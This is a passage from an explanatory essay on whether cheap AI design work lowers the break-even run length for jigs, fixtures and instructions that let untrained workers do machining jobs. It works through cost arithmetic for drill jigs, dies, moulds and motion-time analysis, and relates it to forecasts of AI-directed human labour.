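# Whether AI design automation lowers the fixed cost of redesigning work for novices

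## What has to be paid for when a job is redesigned for novices?

Redesigning work for novices means changing the tools, steps and checks of a job so that someone who has no training in the trade but can follow instructions can do it. Machine shops have done this for more than a century. Jones (1920), in *Jig and Fixture Design*, an American manual for tool designers, gave employing cheaper labour as one of the main reasons for building special tools. A firm has to pay for those tools before it makes the first good part, so if it needs only a handful of parts, it usually leaves the job to a skilled worker. Part of that early cost is engineering work of a kind that AI systems could do far more cheaply than people. How much would that lower the number of parts at which redesign starts to pay?

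### From marking out to a drill jig

Suppose a flat casting needs four holes, two drilled right through and two to a set depth. A skilled worker making one or two such parts marks out the holes first. Using a height gauge and a scriber (a hard point that scratches a fine line in metal), the worker transfers the dimensions from the drawing to the casting, punches a dent at the centre of each hole and scribes a circle around it. The drill then has to start concentric with the circle, and if it wanders, the worker has to notice and draw it back. For the two shallow holes, the worker also has to read a scale or stop and measure. Jones complains that this method is slow and that the holes still vary from part to part. A novice has a more basic difficulty, because nearly every step calls for judgement that takes practice.

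Jones builds up the alternative one improvement at a time. The simplest version is a flat steel plate with the same outline as the casting and a guide hole wherever the casting needs a hole. The worker clamps the plate on top and drills through it, so nobody has to judge the spacing of the holes by eye any more. Next, Jones adds pins to the plate. The worker pushes two sides of the casting against them, which puts the holes in the same place on every part. Set-screws opposite the pins stop the casting from shifting. Finally, the plate gets feet and its own clamp, so the worker doesn't have to look for a loose one. Each addition raises the price of the tool, and Jones keeps asking whether the time saved will cover it. The pins, for instance, pay for themselves only if the shop has a fair number of pieces to drill.

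Drilling depth has to be controlled separately. A worker can feed the drill down to a mark on the machine each time, but Jones prefers to use an adjustable stop if the spindle has one, because it stops the drill at the set depth.

The next hazard is loading a part the wrong way. Jones observes that shops with many low-paid workers often find pieces upside down in the jig, a mistake that can ruin a part after hours of machining. The remedy is to shape the jig so that the part fits only one way. One jig in the book drills two mating parts, one on each face, and the raised metal around its central holes keeps a worker from mounting a part on the wrong face. A simpler example is the advice to give a jig four feet instead of three. A metal chip under one foot makes a three-footed jig tilt unnoticed, but it makes a four-footed jig rock, which anyone can feel.

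The last expense is a written instruction sheet. For jobs with many operations, Jones recommends giving the operator a sheet along with the jig. The sheet lists the operations in order and the tool for each, and the interchangeable guides are numbered so that the operator can pick the right one. The operator then needs few or no instructions from the foreman. A present-day version would add a picture of each step.

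With the jig in place, the operator only has to brush out the chips, load the casting, tighten the clamp, pull the lever and move on to the next hole. Somebody who does this all day learns little about drilling. In *The Efficient Control of Twist Drills*, published in an aircraft-engineering journal, Moore (1946) complained that the spread of drill jigs had caused a steady decline in fully qualified workers, and that too many operators could work only with jigs. This is a tradesman's impression, not a count of workers, but it points to a cost that is easy to miss. Because the jig makes a novice competent at drilling only one part, the firm has to pay for another jig when the part changes.

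Coaching, unlike redesign, leaves the job as it is and supplies the missing skill during the work. In *Human-AI Co-Embodied Intelligence for Scientific Experimentation and Manufacturing* (2025), an AI system watched beginners in a microfabrication cleanroom and cued each step until their patterns were comparable to those of experts. Redesign builds the skill into hardware and written instructions beforehand, so the worker needs no adviser at the bench, but someone has to pay for both before the work starts.

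### The terms

In the usual distinction, a fixture holds a part in a set position while someone works on it, and a jig also guides the tool. People in workshops use the terms more loosely, as Jones complained. McGraw Hill's textbook chapter *Jigs and Fixtures* gives the example of drilling a hole at 45 degrees into a cylinder, where the drill tends to slip off the curved surface and the job may be impossible without a guide. Tooling means all the hardware specific to one job: fixtures, jigs, moulds, dies and gauges.

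The process plan, which planners and supervisors use, lists the operations, their order, and the machines, tools and settings for each. Work instructions are the step-by-step text and pictures that the worker follows at the station. Instructions for a novice have to explain many details that the plan leaves out.

Run length is the total number of parts a firm makes with the redesigned job before changing or dropping it. A shop that drills 50 castings a month for four years has a run length of 2,400. The fixed cost is what the redesign costs before production, regardless of how many parts follow. Dividing the fixed cost by the saving on each part gives the break-even run length, the number of parts needed to recover that cost.

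### The fixed cost, in the order it falls due

The first cost is engineering labour. Someone has to choose which surfaces of the casting will rest against the pins, find places where a clamp can press without bending the casting, decide the order in which to make the holes, pick the machine, draw the jig and write the instructions. Nearly all of this work is thinking, though it draws on facts from the shop. Jones wants the designer to begin by comparing the present cost of the operation with its expected cost under the new tool, and to consult the foreman who will use the jig before drawing anything, because the foreman often has the best idea for it. Jones gives up on exact rules because nearly every jig is different and the result depends on the designer's judgement.

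At larger volumes, choosing a production method requires its own calculation. *Economics of Tooling for Interchangeable Production*, a paper from the early motor industry, compared three ways to drill 100,000 bearing caps: ordinary single-spindle machines, the same machines with four-spindle heads, and purpose-built multiple-spindle machines. It argued that once the volume and variety of parts become too great for a shop mechanic to work out the methods, a plant needs a separate department to set the sequence of operations and select the equipment. That department's work is also engineering labour, and its members need to know how many parts will eventually be made before they can choose well.

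Next the toolroom has to make the jig. If it is cast iron, a patternmaker builds a pattern and a foundry pours the casting. A toolmaker then planes the feet and locating surfaces, bores the guide holes and fits hardened steel bushings, which are sleeves that guide the drill, ground and polished to size. The factory pays for material, machine time and the hours of a highly skilled person, and has to wait some time for the foundry. The toolmaker now needs some of the skill that the operator no longer does, because any error in the position of a bushing is repeated in every part drilled with the jig.

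The next expense is trial runs and debugging, which means making parts to find and correct faults before regular output starts. The last of Jones's twenty rules is to test every jig as soon as the toolroom has finished it, and the book describes typical faults. A clamp can distort the casting slightly, so that the holes are out of line with its surfaces. Chips can collect around a locating pin and hold the part away from its seat. Finding the cause takes thought, but most of the expense is machine time and spoiled parts, and everybody has to wait if the jig goes back to the toolroom.

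Qualification means the measurements and records that a customer, standard or regulator requires before output is accepted. A garden shed bracket may need only the maker's own check, while qualifying an aircraft part can delay production for a long time. The money goes on measuring and record-keeping, and much of the time is spent waiting for someone outside the firm to approve the result.

The final cost is training the first workers, which is mostly the paid time of the workers and whoever shows them the job. A good redesign keeps this training short. Only the first group's training is part of the fixed cost, because the cost of training their replacements depends on how long the job runs and how often people leave.

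Government buyers recognise most of the same items. In the US Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for federal purchasing, *17.103 Definitions* (2025) separates recurring costs, which vary with the quantity produced, from nonrecurring costs, which a contractor generally incurs once. Nonrecurring costs include preproduction engineering, special tooling and test equipment, initial spoilage and rework, specialised workforce training, and plant rearrangement, which matters if the redesigned job needs its machines in a new order. The definition does not list qualification as a separate item.

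The definition exists because a contractor on a multi-year order spreads the one-off costs over all the years, so if the government cancels early, some of those costs are still unrecovered. The contract may therefore provide for a cancellation charge to cover them. A private firm that tools up for a novice often has no such protection and pays for the jig based on a guess about how many parts it will sell.

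AI can do the engineering labour without touching a machine. Cheaper design alone can therefore save at most the design share, which is the fraction of the fixed cost that goes to engineering labour. The other items all involve metal, machines or other people's time.

### Why forecasts about AI depend on the answer

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a note from the research organisation Forethought, describes how advanced AI might multiply physical production in three stages. In the first, "AI-directed human labour", people still do the physical work, while AI systems watch through phone cameras and microphones, advise each worker in real time, propose improvements to whole processes and coordinate large projects. The second stage relies on fully autonomous robot factories and the third on nanotechnology. Davidson and Hadshar expect AI-directed labour to come first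 because it needs only cognitive advances, and they think it could in principle spread quite quickly.

They guess that the gain would bring physical output to about ten times today's level. A factor of 2 comes from more productive workers, based on studies in which the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average. A factor of 3 comes from better-run firms, which is roughly the gap between top firms and the average one. Another factor of 2 comes from people who move into manual work after AI takes over their office jobs. Multiplied together, these factors give 12, which they round down. The forum version of the note, *The industrial explosion*, puts the tenfold gain "within a few years".

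Redesign for novices is relevant to the office workers, although the note does not put it that way, because most of them will never have learned a trade. Either an AI system coaches them through jobs built for skilled people, or someone rebuilds the jobs, and the factor of 2 does not include the cost of rebuilding. If engineering labour makes up most of the fixed cost, cheap AI could make it worthwhile to rebuild many jobs with short runs, which would give the newcomers useful work. If most of the cost is toolmaking, trial runs and approvals, most short-run work stays with the people who already have the skill.

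Coaching might make redesign unnecessary in some work, and the cleanroom result is encouraging. The evidence from ordinary assembly is thinner. *A Vision-Based Framework for Manual Assembly Verification and Adaptive Operator Assistance* (2026) tested camera-based guidance on eight participants, too few to settle much. Full guidance had the highest estimated composite score, but the guidance had no detectable effect on completion time or the number of failed stages. Still, advice through a headset cannot hold a drill square to a casting the way a jig can.

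Davidson and Hadshar call their work a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions. They add that the speed of the rollout will depend on human adaptability and regulation. Their most relevant caveat is in a footnote on the factor of 3 for firms, where they deliberately use a less extreme benchmark than they do for workers. They reason that AI would quickly improve many things about a firm, but that without advanced robotics it would have a much smaller and slower effect on the quality of physical equipment. This limit would apply to jigs and fixtures. A commenter on the forum version passed on David Manheim's objection that worker quality probably has a fatter tail than the note assumes. If so, the gain from bringing everyone up to the level of the best would be larger than estimated.

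The researcher Carl Shulman described much the same stage on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023, in which an untrained worker wears a headset and serves as the hands of an AI coach. He spoke of productivity gains of five or ten times, but called this a naive view because it ignores "the delay of capital adjustment of building new tools for the workers". That delay is the time it takes to do the work behind the fixed costs listed above.

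Some later forecasts rely less on human labor. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, focuses on robots and calculates that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year. The first doubling of overall production would take several years, partly because machine tools would be scarce, and Binder thinks more people might move into factory work while the boom lasts. Toolrooms need machine tools to make jigs, so firms that wanted to employ novices during this boom would have to bid for machine tools against firms that wanted to build robots.

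## How is the break-even run length worked out, and how far can cheaper design lower it?

Tool designers find the break-even run length by dividing the cost of a fixture by the amount it saves on each part. Hoffman's American textbook *Jig and Fixture Design* (2004) gives the example of a $150 lathe fixture that cuts the cost of turning a part from 40 cents to 20 cents. The fixture saves 20 cents per part, so it pays for itself after 750 parts.

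To put this in general form, let F be the fixed cost, c₀ the cost per part of the old method and c₁ the cost per part of the redesigned job. Making N parts costs N × c₀ the old way and F + N × c₁ the new way. The two totals are equal when N × (c₀ − c₁) = F. With s for the saving per part, c₀ − c₁, the break-even run length is

N* = F / s

The saving includes every cost that differs between the two methods, such as wages, machine time, scrap and inspection. The metal usually costs the same either way, so it cancels out.

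A break-even calculation can easily count the tool's cost twice, as Hoffman's comparison of ways to mill 500 guide plates does. Without special tooling, a toolmaker paid $12 an hour mills 25 plates an hour, at 48 cents a plate. With a $35 fixture, an operator paid $7 an hour can mill 45 an hour, at about 15.6 cents a plate. The fixture should therefore break even at 108 plates. Hoffman gets 138 by using a new cost of 22.6 cents a plate, which already includes each plate's share of the $35.

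If the old method also has a fixed cost, F is only the extra fixed cost of the new one. The University of Cambridge's online tutorial *Comparing the costs of processing routes* compares sand casting, which has one-off costs of £100 and running costs of 30p a part, with die casting, at £2,000 and 7p. Dividing the extra £1,900 by the saving of 23p a part gives a break-even run of about 8,260 parts. The tutorial's own figure, taken from its graph, is roughly 9,000.

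Even ordinary skilled machining has a fixed cost. *Informing Additive Manufacturing technology adoption* (2017) gives a company's estimates for a machined stainless-steel blower as €105.00 each in a batch of 20 and €90.97 each in a batch of 60. If the whole difference comes from spreading one fixed cost over more blowers, that cost is about €421 a batch, or a fifth of the total price of 20 blowers. Bulk discounts on metal can explain little of the difference, since metal makes up less than 5% of the small-batch cost.

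### The limit on what cheaper design can do

Suppose engineering labour makes up a share d of the fixed cost, and AI makes that labour k times cheaper. The design part falls from dF to dF/k, while the rest, (1 − d)F, stays as it was. If the saving per part does not change, then

new N* = old N* × [1 − d(1 − 1/k)]

As k grows, the bracket shrinks towards 1 − d, so even free design cannot cut the break-even run length by more than d, the design share. Computer scientists know the same arithmetic as Amdahl's law. Speeding up one part of a program can cut the total running time by no more than that part's share of it.

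If design is half the fixed cost of a job, making design ten times cheaper lowers the break-even run length to 55% of its old value, and making it a hundred times cheaper lowers it to 50.5%. The tenfold cut already achieves nine tenths of the possible reduction, so it hardly matters whether AI makes design ten times or a thousand times cheaper. Design's share of the fixed cost matters much more. For cheaper design alone to reduce the break-even run length tenfold, design would have to be at least 90% of the fixed cost.

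The factor k also has to account for the time people spend checking and correcting the AI's work. In *Exploring generative design AI tools for astronomical instrumentation* (2026), a case study of a chassis for a small satellite, software quickly produced more than 80 designs for different materials and manufacturing methods. The designs were far from ready to manufacture, and some still needed features that would let a machine hold the part. If an engineer has to spend a quarter of the hours the work used to take on corrections like these, k cannot exceed 4, even if the software is free.

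The formula can also be worked backwards to check reported savings. *Quotation for the Value Added Assessment during Product Development and Production Processes* (2010) describes a move from paper drawings and hand-made tooling for castings to a digital design chain. Design time fell to a quarter and cost to a half. Faster design alone could have halved the cost only if design had made up two thirds of the original cost. But the new system also generated the plans for making and checking the tooling, so part of the saving probably came from the workshop.

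### A drill jig with free design

Manufacturing textbooks set problems like this one. Without a jig, a machinist paid $8.00 an hour takes 45 minutes to drill a part. With a jig, a worker paid $6.50 an hour takes 15 minutes. The drilling machine costs $8.75 an hour in both cases. The jig costs $469, made up of $250 for design, $75 for material and $144 for toolmaking. The wages are decades out of date, but the method doesn't depend on them.

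Without the jig, each part takes a machinist and machine three quarters of an hour, at a combined $16.75 an hour, and costs $12.56. With it, each part takes a quarter of an hour at $15.25 an hour and costs $3.81, a saving of $8.75. Ignoring interest, the jig pays for itself with the 54th part. If design were free, only $219 would be left to recover, which would take 26 parts.

That is a cut of about half, because design is 53% of the $469. But these figures leave out trial runs and qualification. If the two together cost $400, the break-even run length rises to 100 parts, or 71 with free design. AI still saves $250, but design is only 29% of the higher fixed cost.

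Most of the saving comes from the jig, not the novice's lower wage. If the machinist used the jig and worked as fast as the novice, each part would cost only 37.5 cents more, and the jig would break even at 56 parts instead of 54. Half of the saving is machine time, which is worth something only if the shop has other work for the machine. Otherwise, the saving drops to $4.38 a part and the break-even run length doubles.

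If the jig saves no time, the novice takes the same 45 minutes as the machinist, and the only saving is the difference in pay, $1.125 a part. It then takes 417 parts to recover the cost, or 195 if the design is free.

| Case | Saving per part | Break-even, design at full price | Break-even, design free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jig as in the problem | $8.75 | 54 | 26 |
| The same, plus $400 for trial runs and qualification | $8.75 | 100 | 71 |
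| Machinist keeps the job and uses the jig | $8.375 | 56 | 27 |
| Shop has no other use for the machine | $4.375 | 108 | 51 |
| Jig saves no time, only wages | $1.125 | 417 | 195 |

The lower wage matters more in Hoffman's guide-plate example, where the toolmaker earns $12 and the operator $7, the fixture doesn't quite double the speed, and the book leaves out machine time. The fixture pays for itself after 108 plates if the operator uses it, but would take 165 if a toolmaker used it at the same pace, so about a third of the saving comes from the lower wage. Redesign for novices therefore pays for itself soonest where the pay gap is wide and the machine is cheap, as in much hand assembly.

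A shop that would buy the drill jig anyway only has to decide whether to adapt it for a novice. Suppose it costs another $100 to write full instructions and change the jig's drawing so that the part fits only one way. The novice's lower wage saves 37.5 cents a part, so the shop recovers the $100 after 267 parts. Nearly all of this assumed cost is engineering labour, so free design would remove nearly all of it. Cheap AI could therefore do more to make an ordinary jig usable by a novice than to justify buying the jig in the first place.

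### Interest and the cost of each batch

The simple division assumes that the firm gets its money back at once and makes all the parts in one run. Ham (1968), an industrial engineer writing for the United Nations Industrial Development Organization, drops both assumptions. He requires the yearly saving to cover a year's depreciation of the tool, interest on its price, taxes and insurance, upkeep, and the cost of setting up the job for each run. He also adds an allowance for overheads to the labour saved. This raises the estimated saving, but the firm gets the extra amount only if it actually spends less on overheads such as supervision.

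To fit this to run length, let i be the yearly rate for interest, taxes, insurance and upkeep, n the number of years the job runs, u the extra cost of each set-up and q the number of parts in a batch. Leaving overheads aside, the break-even run length becomes

N* = F(1 + i × n) / (s − u/q)

Interest and repeated set-ups raise the break-even run length for the drill jig with $400 of trials and qualification from 100 to 160 parts. This assumes a yearly interest rate of 15%, a two-year job, orders of ten parts at a time, and $16.75 per set-up for an hour of the machinist and the machine to mount the jig and check the first part. Free design lowers the break-even to 114 parts. Both figures are about 60% higher than before, so free design still cuts the run length by 29%. Charging interest on the full price for both years slightly overstates the cost, because the early parts have already repaid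 some of it.

Set-up costs are a bigger problem for the jig that saves only wages. In batches of ten, each part bears $1.675 of set-up cost and saves $1.125, so the shop loses money on every part and would never break even, even if the design were free. The jig starts to recover its design cost only in batches of 15 or more.

A shop can make larger batches than its customers order, but then it has to pay to hold stock. Plants produce in batches because each set-up has a fixed cost, as Watkins points out in *The Optimal Production Run*. In the standard model, which Ham also gives, the cheapest batch size rises with the square root of the set-up cost, so a fourfold increase in that cost doubles the batch. If a firm sells 80 of the drilled parts a year, values each at $20 and pays 15% a year to hold stock, its best batch is about 30. Batches of that size would lower the break-even run length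 from 160 to 138.

*Economics of Tooling for Interchangeable Production* recommended that tool engineers know the daily output as well as the total number of parts. If one job of 160 parts finishes in a month and another of the same size takes four years, the second ties up money for much longer and probably needs more set-ups.

### Better designs, families of parts and product changes

AI might also find a better jig, which would raise the saving per part. A busy tool designer may compare two or three ideas, whereas software can try many more. In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (2026), AI agents worked on parts whose computer models had more than a thousand dimensions and other settings. In one task, an agent had 14 simulations, with a wait of up to three hours for each round, to beat an existing design within limits on size and volume. A similar search could look for a jig that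 takes less time to load and clamp.

How much this helps depends on how much the jig already saves. Cutting the drill jig's time from 15 minutes to 10 lowers the break-even run length only from 54 parts to 47, because the jig has already removed most of the old cost. Cutting the wage-only jig's time from 45 minutes to 40 more than doubles its saving and lowers the break-even run length from 417 parts to 196. Free design would have lowered it to 195. When a jig saves little, a small improvement in the design can therefore lower the break-even run length about as much as free design would.

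But faster tools often cost more to make. Hoffman's third option for the guide plates is a $110 fixture that lets the operator mill 150 an hour. It becomes cheaper than the $35 fixture only after 689 plates.

Changing the product can bring larger gains than changing the tools. The US Department of Energy's *Design for Manufacturing, Assembly, and Reliability*, a course for people starting hardware companies, describes a waste-pipe bracket for aircraft. A redesign cut the number of parts from 16 to 3 and the assembly time from 46 minutes to 3. A novice has much less to learn on the new bracket. But an assembly fixture can now save at most three minutes of labour per bracket, so it may be harder to justify.

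Using one design for several similar parts lowers the break-even run length just as cheaper design does. Suppose the shop drills four similar types of casting and pays the $250 design cost once. Each type then carries $62.50 of design cost plus $219 for its own material and toolmaking, and breaks even at 33 parts instead of 54, as it would if design were four times cheaper. If AI then made the design free, the figure would fall only to 26, because sharing has already removed most of the design cost. If all four types could also share a single $469 jig with no extra hardware, each would break even at 14 parts.

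Few families of parts are that convenient. *Modular Mechanism Design Optimization in Large-Scale Systems with Manufacturing Cost Considerations* (2025) groups machine designs so that they can share modules, and finds that the savings can disappear. When the quantities are too small for mass production, the price of individual production applies, and the total can even exceed the cost of making every design separately. An adjustable jig has a similar weakness, because the novice has to set it up again for each change of part and may get it wrong each time.

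The run may also end early. The Department of Energy course lists a "never-ending cycle of design changes" among common mistakes and recommends deciding early on when to freeze the design. It also tells firms to check whether a change will need new tooling. Suppose the shop expects to drill 150 parts and has spent the full $869, but the customer moves a hole after 80. The jig has saved $700, so the shop has lost $169. With free design, it would have spent $619 and come out $81 ahead. Cheaper design therefore makes it less risky to tool up for a product that may change, although the new version may need qualifying again.

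### When the alternatives improve too

The break-even run length depends on the cheapest other way to get the part made, which so far has been a machinist working without AI. When that alternative gets more expensive, redesign breaks even at a shorter run. The Cambridge tutorial mentions that its cost curves leave out the difficulty of finding trained operators. If no machinist is available and an outside shop charges $30 a part, the drill jig breaks even at 18 parts.

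If AI pushes many office workers into manual jobs, as Davidson and Hadshar expect, novices' wages may fall, which would also lower the break-even run length. The effect on this jig is small because the novice spends only 15 minutes on each part. Halving the $6.50 wage lowers the break-even length from 54 parts to 50.

AI also makes some of the alternatives cheaper. Suppose a coaching system, using a camera and headset, lets the $6.50 worker mark out and drill the part without a jig in 45 minutes, as long as the machinist takes, and suppose the system costs nothing. Working without the jig then costs $11.44 a part instead of $12.56, and the break-even run length rises from 54 to 62. If coaching also cuts the time to 30 minutes, the break-even run length rises to 124. Even if design were free, it would be 58, which is still above the original 54.

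Free design cuts the fixed cost by a fraction d. If better alternatives cut the saving per part by the same fraction, the break-even run length doesn't change. In the drill-jig problem, this would happen if alternatives removed a little over half of the saving, or 29% of it when the fixed cost includes the $400 for trials and qualification.

Coaching weakens the case for the wage-only jig even more. Once a coached novice can do the job without a jig in 45 minutes, a jig that also takes 45 minutes saves nothing, and no run is long enough to repay its cost. A jig that makes the work faster keeps more of its advantage. It is unclear whether coaching can do this in ordinary shops, because there is little evidence from outside the cleanroom. Coaching could also lower the fixed cost of redesign, because a coached worker with a jig needs less detailed instructions and less training time.

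Robots could replace the novice more readily than the jig. Carmakers have already piloted humanoid robots to handle parts in their plants. But drilling a casting to size takes more precision than handling parts, and a robot has its own fixed costs for grippers, programming and safety.

Suppose, though, that a robot cost $3 an hour, needed no such outlay and could drill the part without a jig in 45 minutes. A novice with the jig would still be cheaper, at $3.81 a part against the robot's $8.81, but the jig would need 94 parts to break even, or 44 with free design. If the robot could also use the jig and took 15 minutes, like the novice, each part would cost $2.94 and the jig would break even at 80 parts, so the shop would still have a reason to pay for the jig but not to hire the novice.

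## How much of the fixed cost is engineering labour?

Design made up 53% of the fixed cost for the drill jig, or 29% when trial runs and qualification are included. This share limits how far free design can lower the break-even run length. Good figures for other kinds of tooling are scarce, probably because toolmakers usually quote a single price and have little reason to itemize it. In the most usable figures, the design share is about half for a simple jig and 5 to 15% for a stamping die, the hard steel tool that cuts or bends sheet metal in a press.

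### Simple jigs and machine programs

The drill-jig figures come from an exercise for students, so they reflect what its author thought plausible and may differ from what any shop paid. For fixtures that hold parts for milling and turning, there seems to be no reliable estimate of engineering labour's share of the fixed cost.

In sheet-metal work, a program can replace the drill jig. A computer-controlled (CNC) punch press positions every hole, so nobody has to mark out the sheet. Davis (2013), in *Job shop estimating*, gives the example of a program that takes two hours to prepare at $75 an hour, or $150.

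The part may also need some cheap "soft" tooling. In a 2018 article from SAE International, the president of a New Jersey metal fabricator said that such tooling typically costs $75 to $500, and that a supplier may lend a tool from its stock for free. Leaving out trials, the $150 program is the whole fixed cost if the tool is free, two thirds of it with a $75 tool, and 23% with a $500 tool. Engineering labour can therefore make up most of the fixed cost when a shop uses machines and tools it already owns, but free programming would then save only $150.

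### Stamping dies

The clearest price breakdown for dies, ABIS Mould's *How Much Does A Metal Stamping Die Cost?*, puts design and engineering at 5 to 15% of the price, material at 20 to 40%, machining and processing at 30 to 50%, and tryout and validation at 10 to 15%. These are rules of thumb from a company that sells dies, and die prices vary a great deal. *Die Science*, a column in the metalworking magazine *The Fabricator*, describes quotes from different shops that differed by more than 50%.

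In the New Jersey fabricator's own example, a customer was buying 4,000 power-supply chassis a month, and an $85,000 set of hard tooling cut the price from $22 to $15 each. At a saving of $7 a part, the tooling breaks even after about 12,100 parts. If design was 5 to 15% of the tooling's cost, free design would lower the break-even point to between 10,300 and 11,500 parts, which the customer would reach between five days and two weeks sooner.

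Those percentages assume that tryout goes roughly to plan. *Ask the Stamping Expert* (Vacca, 2018) describes a case from a reader whose company builds its own progressive dies, which form a part in stages as a metal strip moves through the press. The company had estimated that its latest die would cost $38,000. Building it took about 12 weeks, and getting it to run at speed took another five, during which the strip misfed several times and damaged the die. The company spent another $23,500 on engineering, supervision, toolmakers, press time and set-up, plus about $6,200 on purchases.

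The overrun was 44% of the final $67,700. If design was 5 to 15% of the original estimate, it was 3 to 8% of the final cost. Some of the $23,500 was also engineering labour, though the reader didn't say how much. Even if all of it was, engineering would be at most 43% of the final cost.

Vacca, who directs engineering at a stamping company, blamed the reader's design process. Vacca thinks a robust design needs little debugging, and that some features that raise the price of a die, such as thicker plates and extra stations, are worth paying for. Vacca's company goes through a checklist of hundreds of past mistakes before each build, and says it eliminated debugging on some of its last five tools and kept it to a minimum on the others.

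If Vacca is right, the design share understates what AI could save on dies. Free design would have saved the reader's company at most $5,700 of the original estimate. A better design that prevented the whole overrun would have saved $29,700, even at the same design cost. The design share limits the savings only if AI makes design cheaper and changes nothing else.

### Injection moulds

Mould makers' estimates of design costs vary too widely for an average to be useful. ABIS Mould's *Breaking Down Injection Mold Costs* estimates 20 to 40 hours of engineering for a simple two-cavity mould at $75 to $150 an hour, or $1,500 to $6,000 in total. Boyan Manufacturing's *The importance of knowing the injection mold cost* gives the usual design fee as $100 to $300. It describes a skilled designer who charges $30 to $40 an hour and finishes eight to ten simple moulds in a 12-hour day.

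Another vendor, ZetarMold, attributes 40 to 50% of the cost of an example $10,000 mould to machining labour. At that price, Boyan's fee would be 1 to 3% of the total, while ABIS's figures would put design at 15 to 60%. The top of that range is implausible because machining labour would take at least the remaining 40%, leaving nothing for steel.

Lower pay explains only part of the gap. Boyan's designer spends less than an hour and a half on each mould, which suggests that the designer is probably adapting a standard layout. If so, reuse has already removed most of the design cost, much as sharing one design among four castings did for the drill jig, and AI can save little more. AI could save more in a shop that designs each mould from scratch.

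### Aircraft tooling and assembly lines

Aircraft cost studies seem at first to show how much of the fixed cost is engineering labour. *Aircraft Airframe Cost Estimating Relationships* (Hess and Romanoff, 1987), a study from the research organisation RAND, uses data on 34 military aircraft to give separate equations for engineering, tooling, manufacturing and quality-control hours. Virginia Tech's course slides, *Cost Considerations* (2024), still present a RAND model with the same four categories, which estimates the hours from an aircraft's weight, top speed and the number built. RAND's *New Processes for the Estimation of Military Airframe Costs* is more detailed, with hours per pound for seven materials and six categories of labour.

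In aircraft cost models, engineering hours go mostly into designing the aircraft, which the manufacturer has to pay for no matter who assembles it. Tooling hours cover both designing the tools and building them. So comparing the two categories doesn't show how much of an assembly jig's cost is design, and there seems to be no good public figure.

The usual figure for fixtures is 10 to 20% of the cost of an assembly line. The trade magazine Assembly gives this range for dedicated fixtures, which are made for one part or operation. The review *Flexible fixture design and automation* (2001) had already given the same range for designing and making fixtures, as a share of the cost of a whole manufacturing system. Gothwal and Raj (2017), in *Different aspects in design and development of flexible fixtures*, repeated it in nearly the same words. The later publications may have copied the range,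 so the three together are weaker evidence than three separate measurements would be.

The range covers the full cost of fixtures, so the share for design must be smaller. If design made up 53% of the cost of each fixture, as it did for the drill jig, making fixture design free would save 5 to 11% of the cost of the system. This estimate excludes engineering labour in the rest of the system, such as planning the stations. For a firm that already owns the benches and machines, fixtures may be most of what it has to buy, which would bring the maximum saving much closer to 53% of its spending.

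### Analysing the work and writing it down

On a manual line, someone also has to work out how the worker should move. Engineers can do this with a predetermined motion time system, which is a table of standard times for elementary motions such as reaching and grasping. They break the job into those motions and add up the times. In MTM-1, the most detailed version of the Methods-Time Measurement system, it takes 12 lines to analyse tightening a nut with a spanner, which is just under four seconds of work.

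*Manufacturing Work Measurement System Evaluation* (Arthur Young & Company, 1987), a guide for US Air Force contractors, reports estimates of the analyst's time from the organisations that sell these systems. Analysing one minute of work takes 250 minutes with MTM-1, and 150 and 50 minutes with the coarser MTM-2 and MTM-3. At the MTM-1 rate, the nut alone would take about a quarter of an hour. *Comparison of MTM-1, MTM-2 and MTM-3* (Sarkar, 2013) reproduces an MTM Association table that also gives 250 minutes for MTM-1, but only 100 for MTM-2 and 35 for MTM-3. The 1987 estimates include documenting the method, which might explain part of the difference.

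The rival MOST systems save time by treating each movement of an object as one standard sequence. Their vendor estimates that analysis takes 25 minutes for each minute of short, repetitive work, 10 minutes for ordinary work and 2 to 5 minutes for long jobs that vary. These estimates leave out the time spent defining the method, so they make MOST look quicker to apply, compared with MTM, than it is.

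Such an analysis can be expensive compared with a simple jig. Suppose the 15 minutes it takes to drill a casting with the jig are all handwork, and an analyst earns the machinist's $8 an hour. MTM-1 would then take 62.5 hours and cost $500, more than the jig. MTM-3, which suits cycles of 4 to 15 minutes, would take 9 to 12.5 hours and cost $70 to $100. If the shop spends $100 on the MTM-3 analysis and $400 on trials and qualification, engineering labour makes up 36% of the fixed cost instead of 29%.

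Software had already cut much of this labour by the 1980s. Vendors told Arthur Young & Company that computer versions of MTM-1 and MTM-2 were five to ten times faster than working by hand, and the MTM-1 program could also print instructions for the operator. The program cost between $36,000 and $39,500 with training and installation, far too much for a shop that wanted to drill a few hundred castings. Benter, Neumann and Kuhlang (2026) had someone perform a job in virtual reality and used software to turn the recording into an MTM analysis, which took less time than the manual method. Small shops that never bought such software probably have the most left to save.

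The time needed to write the instructions is harder to estimate. A list of motions is a useful start, but a novice also needs pictures and warnings, and someone should test the text on a person who has never done the job. There seems to be no reliable figure for how many hours this takes per minute of the work described.

### The shares side by side

The last column gives the most by which free engineering labour could lower the break-even run length if nothing else changed.

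| Kind of redesign | Where the figures come from | Engineering labour | Making and material | Tryout | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple drill jig | Textbook exercise, decades old | 53% | 47% | Not counted | 53% |
| Drill jig with trials and qualification | Same exercise plus an assumed $400 | 29% | 25% | 46%, including qualification | 29% |
| Drill jig with trials, qualification and motion analysis | Same, plus $100 for MTM-3 | 36% | 23% | 41%, including qualification | 36% |
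| CNC program and soft tooling | Davis, 2013, and SAE International, 2018 | 23–100% | 0–77% | Not counted | 23–100% |
| Machining fixture | No good figure | – | – | – | Unknown |
| Simple injection mould at $10,000 | Undated pages from three vendors | 1–3%, or 15% and up | Machining labour alone 40–50% | Not separated | 1% to under 60% |
| Stamping die | ABIS Mould, undated | 5–15% | 70–85% | 10–15% | 5–15% |
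| Progressive die with long debugging | Vacca, 2018, with an assumed design share | 3–8%, plus part of the overrun | 48–53% | 44%, including some engineering | 3–43% |
| Aircraft assembly tooling | RAND studies combine tool design and toolmaking | – | – | – | Unknown |
| Manual assembly line | Fixtures at 10–20% of the system, with the drill jig's design share | 5–11% for fixture design alone | – | – | At least 5–11% |

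### Larger, harder and more precise tools

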